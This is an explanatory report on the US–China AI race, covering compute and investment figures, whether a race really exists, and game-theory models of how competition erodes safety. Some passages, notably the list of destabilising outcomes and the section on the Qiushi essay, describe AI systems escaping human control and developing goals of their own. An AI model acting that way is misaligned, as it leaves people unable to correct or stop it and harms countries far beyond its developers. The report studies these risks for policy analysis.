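# The AI race and its risks for countries outside the leading group

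## Which countries lead in AI, and what does it mean to be outside?

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A few companies are competing, most of them in the United States and China, and both governments treat leadership in the technology as a national goal. Analysts disagree about whether "race" is the right word. About 190 other countries build no AI of this class. Some of them supply parts to the leaders, and nearly all use the products. But they have little say in how the leaders build, test and govern the technology, as the Cornell researcher Aditya Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*.

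The leading group consists of the top AI companies and the countries that host them. Every other country is outside it, however rich. Outside countries with enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to influence events are called middle powers. They include Japan, India, Brazil, Canada and the larger European states.

### The leading group in December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, write software or work through a long task on a computer, whereas an older program might only have read X-rays. A system that counts as frontier AI today will probably no longer do so within months.

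Three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lead AI development in the United States. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes them as the largest engines of AI innovation and as geopolitical actors in their own right. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes China's field as a changing group of dozens of labs, any of which may take the lead. DeepSeek, for example, was little known abroad before early 2025, when its sudden success cut about $1 trillion from the value of American technology shares.

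All these companies depend on compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. The most recent estimates of who has compute come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts notable models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, tracks where researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now work.

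| | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| NeurIPS authors in 2025, by place of work | 34% | 41% | 25% | Carnegie Endowment |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France and the UK 1 each | Stanford HAI |

The compute figures count chips by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, so the 18% overstates what outside governments could command in a crisis. China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and the median figure of 660,000 would be roughly a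 third of all China's compute. Domestic production does not yet make up China's shortfall, as Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute this year as Nvidia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the continent will hold about 5% of the world's compute in 2031, against 15% for China.

Investment is even more lopsided. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The real ratio is probably smaller, because China also invests through state guidance funds, which are pools of government-backed capital. These funds complicate the comparison, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

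China's lead among researchers is new. In 2022 the United States employed 46% of the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample and China 27%. The sample includes more than 10,000 authors but covers only one conference, and it may miss company staff whose work stays secret. Stanford HAI, which counts AI researchers and developers more broadly, still finds the most in the United States, but the number who move there each year has fallen by 89% since 2017. By either measure, the two leaders strongly attract talent from the rest of the world. Europe keeps only 60% of the top researchers it educates, compared with 89% for the United States.

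The tally of models also needs to be read with care. Epoch AI's staff, who supply the list to Stanford HAI, choose by hand which models are notable, and a model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works there. The tally also gives small and huge models equal weight. Poleg weighted Epoch AI's list by the compute used to train each model and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

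### How far behind is everyone else?

Most users of frontier AI don't have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a company that runs it on its own machines. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with enough compute can then run the model, and the developer cannot switch it off.

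For an outside country, much depends on the frontier premium, the gap in ability between the best AI systems and the cheap or open alternatives. Estimates vary. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A Mozilla report, which Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimated a four-month lag for the Chinese models and found them drastically cheaper to use. The lag is longer in cyber ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the strongest open-weight model trails the closed frontier by six months or more.

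Other measures make the gap look trivial. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, and Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7% in March. The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. Arena's scores have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between two of them means little by itself. A lag in days is easier to use, since a government can estimate from it roughly how long it would wait for an open equivalent. But public tests can only rank models that outsiders can try, and a company may keep a stronger one for itself or for select partners.

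Governments can also widen the gap on purpose through export controls, which require a licence to supply a technology to foreigners. American controls on advanced chips are best known for their effect on China, but the Biden administration also sorted countries into three tiers with different access to the chips. India, Singapore and Malaysia would have faced caps under this scheme, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). By May 2025, the Trump administration was reportedly planning to ease the scheme.

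Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could together leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Chinese labs publish the strongest open-weight models, so measures that slow them would also lower the quality of the models that a hospital in Nairobi, for example, can download.

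### Outside countries are not alike

Some outside countries make things that the leaders cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon, and Taiwan produces 92% of leading-edge chips, according to *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). Stanford HAI finds that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A government that hosts such a company has leverage because it can withhold products that the United States or China would need years to replace.

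The same position is also dangerous, more so for Taiwan than for the Netherlands. Both leaders depend on the island's factories, and neither would want the other to control them. The leverage may also weaken, since TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. For now the trade is lucrative. *US AI imports surge, report finds* (Cueto, 2026) cites research by the insurer Allianz Trade, which found that exports of chips, computing equipment and related goods doubled between 2014 and 2025, to $3.8 trillion. Asia supplied most of them.

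Germany and Canada can afford the best AI on the market but would struggle to replace it. Canada released one notable model in 2025 and Germany released none. Europe's only two came from France and Britain. Stanford HAI counts $505 million in German public contracts for AI over the twelve years to 2024. American private investors put more than that into AI on an average day in 2025. Public contracts and private investment aren't directly comparable, and Germany has private investors too, but these caveats probably don't account for such a large gap. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France used to lead in supercomputing but now play marginal roles in the large chip clusters on which AI runs.

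Rich countries that buy AI from abroad are vulnerable to decisions made by others. Chatham House expects Europe's dependence on American cloud services to last despite the continent's efforts to build alternatives. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation. Germany is hardly a weak state, and a company would hesitate to give up its market, but Canada has less bargaining power.

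The Philippines and Kenya are more exposed and have fewer ways to respond. The Philippines sells call-centre and back-office services to foreign companies, and Kenya sells them digital work such as data labelling. AI can do a growing part of that work. Neither country makes a component that the leaders need, and both have to share the 18% of compute outside the United States and China with Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe. Language is another handicap. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), a summary of Vashistha's essay, mentions continuing gaps in training data and in the languages that models cover. However, a country that could never afford its own model may gain a great deal from a free one.

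Many countries fit more than one description. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of an AI chip, and also released five notable models in 2025. India has the diplomatic weight of a middle power and exports services, as the Philippines does. None of these countries can match the leaders alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the same judgement about every middle power, but offers some hope for what they could do together.

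### What counts as a destabilising outcome

Most of the problems AI may cause these countries are familiar ones, such as firms closing, prices changing or a ministry buying the wrong software. A destabilising outcome is a more serious shock to a country's security, economy or self-government, one it cannot absorb in the ordinary way through its budget, courts, police, insurers, allies or next election. The threshold depends on the country. Losing an export industry could bankrupt a small state but barely affect the national accounts of a large one.

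- An accident: an AI system fails badly, or escapes human control, and the damage crosses borders.
- War: the leaders fight over AI or over the chips behind it, and other countries suffer as battlefields, allies or trading partners.
- Domination: one state or company gains so large a lead that it can dictate terms to everyone else.
- Withheld access: a government or company cuts a country off from models, chips or cloud services that it has come to rely on.
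- Cyberattack: criminals or hostile states use capable models against banks, hospitals or power grids.
- Economic loss: AI takes over the work that a country sells abroad, and the profits and tax revenue go elsewhere.

The harm that an accident or a bid for domination could cause depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier labs believe in scaling laws, the pattern that models improve as developers make them larger and add data and compute. If the pattern holds, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could be three to five years away, though other researchers are more sceptical. Segal adds that if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers may never catch up. Such systems also raise fears of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop them. This would also harm countries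 that had no part in building them.

### Costs of the race and costs of AI

It is fair to blame the race only for harms that would be smaller if the same AI arrived more slowly or without rivals. Other harms come from AI itself.

If a call centre in Manila closes because software now answers the phones, the lost contracts are a harm from AI in general, since a company with no competitors would have sold that software too. But if competition brought the software in three years instead of ten, the race caused the job losses of workers who would otherwise have retired or retrained in the meantime. A blockade of Taiwan to stop a rival from getting chips would more clearly be a result of the race, because without a rival there would be no reason for it.

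The race can also cause harm by making developers careless. A company might cut its safety tests from six months to six weeks because a competitor is about to release a model. If the company's own model then causes harm that the longer tests would have prevented, developing the same abilities more slowly would have avoided that harm.

Competition between AI leaders sometimes helps outside countries, giving them some protection and some of their best bargains. A single leader with no rivals would find it easier to dominate the world, and it would have little reason to sell cheaply or publish its models. Slowing AI development and removing rivals can also have opposite effects, since a monopolist might move slowly and still charge what it liked.

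No one can observe how AI would have developed in the 2020s with only one company, or with the same companies and twice the time, so judgements about the race's effects rest on indirect evidence. This includes formal models of competition, experiments with people under competitive pressure, and records of how companies and governments acted when a rival was close behind.

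## Are the United States and China really racing?

People use "AI race" for three different contests. Companies compete for customers and capital, and states compete for economic and military strength. The third contest would be a race to build superintelligence, in which the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every other actor. Much of the disagreement about whether a race exists arises because people have different contests in mind.

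A company that comes second in AI sales still has a business, and a country that comes second in industrial AI can still grow rich from it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, AI has a finish line only if systems that pass some threshold begin to improve themselves at enormous speed. A contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that even superintelligence would settle the race. Chinese labs follow American ones closely, so the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

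| Contest | What winning means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | Customers and capital | Heavy spending, low prices, frequent releases |
| Between states | Growth, exports, military strength | National plans, public money, military contracts |
| Sprint to superintelligence | A decisive strategic advantage | Pooled compute, secrecy about the best models, refusal to sell a rival anything useful |

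### The evidence for a race

American and Chinese companies are clearly competing. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) reports that American firms spent $471 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024, about four times as much as Chinese firms. Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) describes a "model race" that keeps escalating. Chinese firms compete on price. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the weights of leading models and charge a fraction of what American rivals do, sometimes less than a tenth.

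Governments also compete openly. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese writers usually reject zero-sum thinking but don't deny the rivalry. A January 2026 commentary in China Daily called it "real and unavoidable", and another, in China-US Focus, described an opportunity to break the West's technological monopolies. Al Majalla cites reports that Beijing was preparing to spend $295 billion of public money on AI and data centres over five years. American private investors put in nearly as much in 2025 alone.

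Armed forces already use AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. Armed forces would want that speed even if nobody ever built superintelligence.

Most of the evidence for a race comes from advisers and companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. The commission only advises Congress, so its proposal is weak evidence of what the government is doing. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the firms that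 explicitly aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective.

Better evidence comes from the leading American labs. In 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic's Jack Clark, that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Rapid self-improvement would begin with automated research. The signatories also asked for tools to pace that work, so some of the people leading it want to be able to slow it down.

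Some analysts believe the governments are racing too. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Another contributor to the Lowy Institute goes further, arguing that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Späth likewise considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two leaders, though not for anyone else. These are claims about what governments believe, so what each government has said and done matters.

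### Who promotes the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race between the United States and China is largely fictional. He found that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted nearly all the talk of a Chinese bid for superintelligence. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the paper describes the race to AGI that does exist as "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

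*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, returns to the subject and examines technology firms as power brokers. One of the co-authors drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The history starts in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

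Other firms found the argument just as useful:

- Military contracts: Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- Lighter regulation: in 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
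- Other favours: OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.
- Investment: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that now manages over $1.5 billion.

American companies may also benefit abroad from the arms-race framing. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls it "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it can win them the patronage of other governments that fear being left behind. A country outside the leading group may therefore end up paying for a race it has no chance of winning. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive.

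A person who profits from a claim may still be right. Some of those who warned about China sincerely expected AGI soon and thought that an authoritarian state should not get it first. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for tighter export controls on those grounds. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two of the research institutes that shaped President Biden's China policy. But the lobbying record shows that American officials heard about China's aims largely from people who wanted something from them, so they had good reason to check those claims against Chinese sources.

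The Biden and Trump administrations also disagreed about what winning would mean. Biden's advisers increasingly believed that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would dominate, and they tried to hold China back. Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers rejected this view. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Talk of a race grew louder under Trump, even as the goal shifted from building AGI first towards gaining market share.

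### What does China want?

China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy, raise growth and ease the effects of an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which made countries rich and powerful but did not give the first country to have them permanent control over everyone else.

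In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing promises to "explore development paths" for AGI. Transformer reads the phrase as cautious and uncommitted. The Chinese term is also broader than the English one, closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks AI must learn to act in the physical world.

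A government's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its public plans, which can conceal secret ones. A state-led effort to build AGI at scale would need to bring the country's compute under central direction, and Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds no sign yet of the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still publish the weights of leading models. A lab that is behind can gain users this way, but a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to let its rival download the models.

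China's restraint may be due more to a shortage of chips than to a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital to put everything into scale. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. If so, a larger supply of chips could change China's aims, and the present evidence would be little help in predicting what Beijing would do then.

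### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that suggests the government is concerned with more than factories and growth. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing wrote, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (*Qiushi*, 2026), kept the warning.

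According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same post cautions that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, that the essay may express only the journal's view, and that it does not call for slowing down. But Beijing's AI safety framework also warns of a self-accelerating trend, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers fear.

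Both camps can cite the essay. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has accepted part of the reasoning behind a sprint, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. But Qing Yuan presents the explosion as a danger to everyone and never as an advantage for China to seize. Qing Yuan also accuses unnamed countries of turning AI into a security issue and repeatedly imposing export controls, and blames them for the loss of trust between the great powers. The essay suggests that some people close to the Party leadership now worry about superintelligence, but it does not show that China is trying to build it first.

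### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that the language of racing could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Contributors to a Cambridge collection, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), go further. They argue that the idea of an AI arms race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's summary in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

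To join a sprint, a government's leaders would probably have to believe four things:

1. Superintelligence is close enough to plan for.
2. The first to build it could overpower everyone else.
3. They could keep control of it.
4. Their rival would build it anyway if they held back.

Race talk most directly affects the fourth belief. American officials say that China is sprinting, and they cut off its supply of chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States means to hold their country back, so they speed up their own programme, which Americans then take as proof that China is sprinting. Rendall and colleagues think that this could make China feel compelled to race even if it is not racing now. There is already some sign of this effect. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global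 dominance", had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The other three beliefs limit how much talk of a race can influence leaders. Leaders who doubt that superintelligence is near have little reason to take risks to build it, whatever the rival says. Leaders who expect to lose control of it have a reason to stop, as the *Qiushi* essay suggests.

American behaviour since 2025 doesn't look like an all-out race. Washington cut regulation and promoted data centres, as a racing government would, but it also let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. It later allowed sales of the more capable H200 under certain conditions. White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. That argument makes sense if the two countries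 are competing for markets, but it would be strange for a government that expected whoever reached superintelligence first to rule the world.

China has moved closer to American thinking about AI. Its newest Five-Year Plan mentions AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and jacquesthibs finds that Chinese lab leaders now discuss self-improving AI openly, though they seem to believe in AGI more than in superintelligence. Al Majalla cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some advanced Chinese models.

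Talk of a race may have contributed to these changes, but AI also became far more capable over the same period, which could also explain them. A Chinese lab would have taken an interest in self-improving systems even if no American had mentioned a race. Qing Yuan's complaint is about export controls and exclusive groups of countries, so American actions have probably influenced Beijing more than American rhetoric has.

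There is clear evidence that companies are racing each other and that the two states are in a broader rivalry, in which Washington wants the world to use American technology and Beijing wants AI throughout its economy. The leading American companies have probably begun a sprint to superintelligence, and a few Chinese firms have declared similar aims. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) judged that the two states were not yet in such a sprint. The events of 2026 have weakened that judgement but not overturned it. It should be abandoned if Beijing pools the country's compute and stops its companies from publishing their best models, or if Washington ends chip sales to China altogether.

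## Why might competitors take risks that other countries would refuse?

Anyone who builds a dangerous technology in competition with others must decide how much speed to give up for safety, a choice researchers call the safety-performance trade-off. Formal models of this trade-off show what makes competitors reckless, and why a risk that makes sense to a competitor may not make sense to a country outside the race. The models can't measure how dangerous the AI race is.

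### A worked example

This game uses arbitrary numbers for illustration. Two racers want to build the same powerful AI, and each can work carefully or hastily. A careful winner never causes a disaster, while a hasty winner causes one 20% of the time. A hasty racer beats a careful one 80% of the time, and racers who work the same way are equally likely to win. Each racer values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at 0.2, and a disaster at 0.

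| One racer's average payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Racer is careful | 0.6 | 0.328 |
| Racer is hasty | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The 0.68 is the expected payoff for a hasty racer with a careful rival. The hasty racer wins 80% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, which contributes 0.64. The rival wins the other 20% of the time, an outcome worth 0.2 to the hasty racer, which contributes 0.04. The 16% of races that end in disaster contribute nothing.

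Each racer does better by being hasty, whether its rival is hasty or careful, so both choose haste and each gets 0.48. If both had been careful, each would have gotten 0.6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither racer is malicious or stupid.

Now suppose the racers are friendlier, and each values the other's safe win at 0.8. If both are careful, each gets 0.9. A racer who turned hasty against a careful rival would get only 0.8, so neither has a reason to switch. But mutual haste is also stable, because each racer gets 0.72 and would get only 0.712 by becoming careful alone. The friendlier racers can reach the good outcome, but only if each trusts the other to be careful.

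A more dangerous technology changes the original, hostile game in the same way. Once a hasty winner would cause a disaster more than 30% of the time, it becomes stable for both sides to be careful. But it also remains stable for both to rush until that figure passes about 55%, so two rational racers can stay stuck with a worse-than-even chance of survival. Real governments might not accept odds that bad, but Rendall and colleagues think officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

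### The country with no move

The example can also include a third country that cannot win and has no choice to make. Its risk of disaster is zero if both racers are careful, 16% if one is hasty, and 20% if both are. The country gains nothing from the added risk, because one of the racers wins the prize either way.

In the hostile game, a racer who turns hasty against a careful rival gains 0.08, while the rival loses 0.272 and the outside country faces a 16% risk of disaster. Economists call these harms externalities because they fall on parties that had no part in the decision. The racer has no selfish reason to consider them, so it would make the same choice if there were 190 outside countries instead of one.

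An agreement between the racers would make each of them consider the other's losses, but they could still ignore everyone else's. In the worked game this does no harm, because racers who cooperate choose care and the risk disappears. But when speed is valuable in itself, the racers may agree on a level of risk that suits only them.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race between AI developers who copy whichever strategy is doing well. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, developers as a group do better with unsafe work as long as the chance of a setback is below 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe work divided by that of safe work. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, this limit is 33%. At that speed, when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, the developers would all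 be better off working safely but drift into unsafe work anyway.

Han and colleagues warn that regulation could reduce welfare when the risk is below the lower limit, but they average welfare only over the developers. A country that would share the harm of a disaster without sharing the prize would hardly accept a risk of one in three.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows the same gap in a model of three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating software research to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much compute each lab may use for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, so the results are not a forecast. The common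 limit is the one that best serves the three labs and ignores losses to anyone else, so an outside country might well want the labs to go even slower.

Externalities can also be benefits, which the worked game leaves out. For example, a country with a heavy burden of disease might accept some risk to have powerful AI ten years sooner.

### Enmity, crowding and knowledge of rivals

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

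A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins safely instead. In the worked game, enmity was 0.8 between the hostile racers and 0.2 between the friendly ones.

Suppose that there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

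s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety. A higher μ makes teams safer because winning then depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give for four cases:

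| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The model's percentages mean little for real AI, but the comparisons between them are informative. Risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it has little to lose. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the next team. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity between teams, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster.

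More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A weak and reckless team is then less likely to win a crowded race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Outside countries therefore face a trade-off, since having several suppliers to choose from gets them better prices but usually increases the risk.

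### When a small lead decides the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add an element of luck. Two states compete for a powerful military technology. Each state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, and state 1 wins with this probability:

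P(1 wins) = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

In this logistic formula, m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

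Decisive races are usually more dangerous because each reduction in safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information about rivals' capabilities. States that have this information may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead in performance settles the race, is high. In their main simulation, private information becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6. States that know they are nearly level respond strongly to decisiveness, so both quickly restore their safety measures when it falls. A weak state that can't see its rival's capability assumes that it is behind and takes risks, and a fall in decisiveness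 reduces its risk-taking less.

They use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The case fits the model's logic about laggards but is weak evidence for the model's main claim, because it shows a state building more weapons but gives little evidence of whether it built them less safely.

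It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that describe progress as fast and certain probably believe the race is highly decisive. Many leaders of frontier labs believe in scaling laws and describe progress this way. Public tests also show which labs have similar capabilities. If these beliefs are right, AI is close to the worst case in their model, a decisive race between well-matched rivals who can see each other's progress. Even if the beliefs are hype, they may cause some of the danger.

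The basic model understates one risk because it lets only the winner cause a disaster, whereas every AI lab trains and releases many systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's choices to affect the danger too, both states invest less in safety, since each now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. They describe the combined risk from both states as the risk to "a neutral third party". An outside country is in this position if it can neither join the race nor find out how strong the racers are.

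### Dangerous laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that learn about a technology over time, moving up through three levels of knowledge. At the top level, the technology is completely safe. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is therefore less likely to cause a disaster.

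A state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first, so it has reason to wait. A state that is behind will probably lose if it waits, so it deploys at once if it hates losing and its present technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The race is often safest when the laggard has no real chance and gives up.

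Stafford and colleagues prove that, for some ranges of risk and rates of progress, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by how well the basic technology works. When this product is small, both states wait for the safe version and there is no risk. At middling values, the race is more dangerous when the states are tied than when one is ahead, and at high values the reverse is true. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a simplified race game.

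China looks like a capable laggard, months behind and short of compute. American chip controls might push it so far back that it stops trying to win, which would make the race safer. But they could also make it more hostile while leaving it close enough to take risks to win. The model doesn't establish which outcome is more likely, but it suggests that slowing a rival doesn't always make the race safer.

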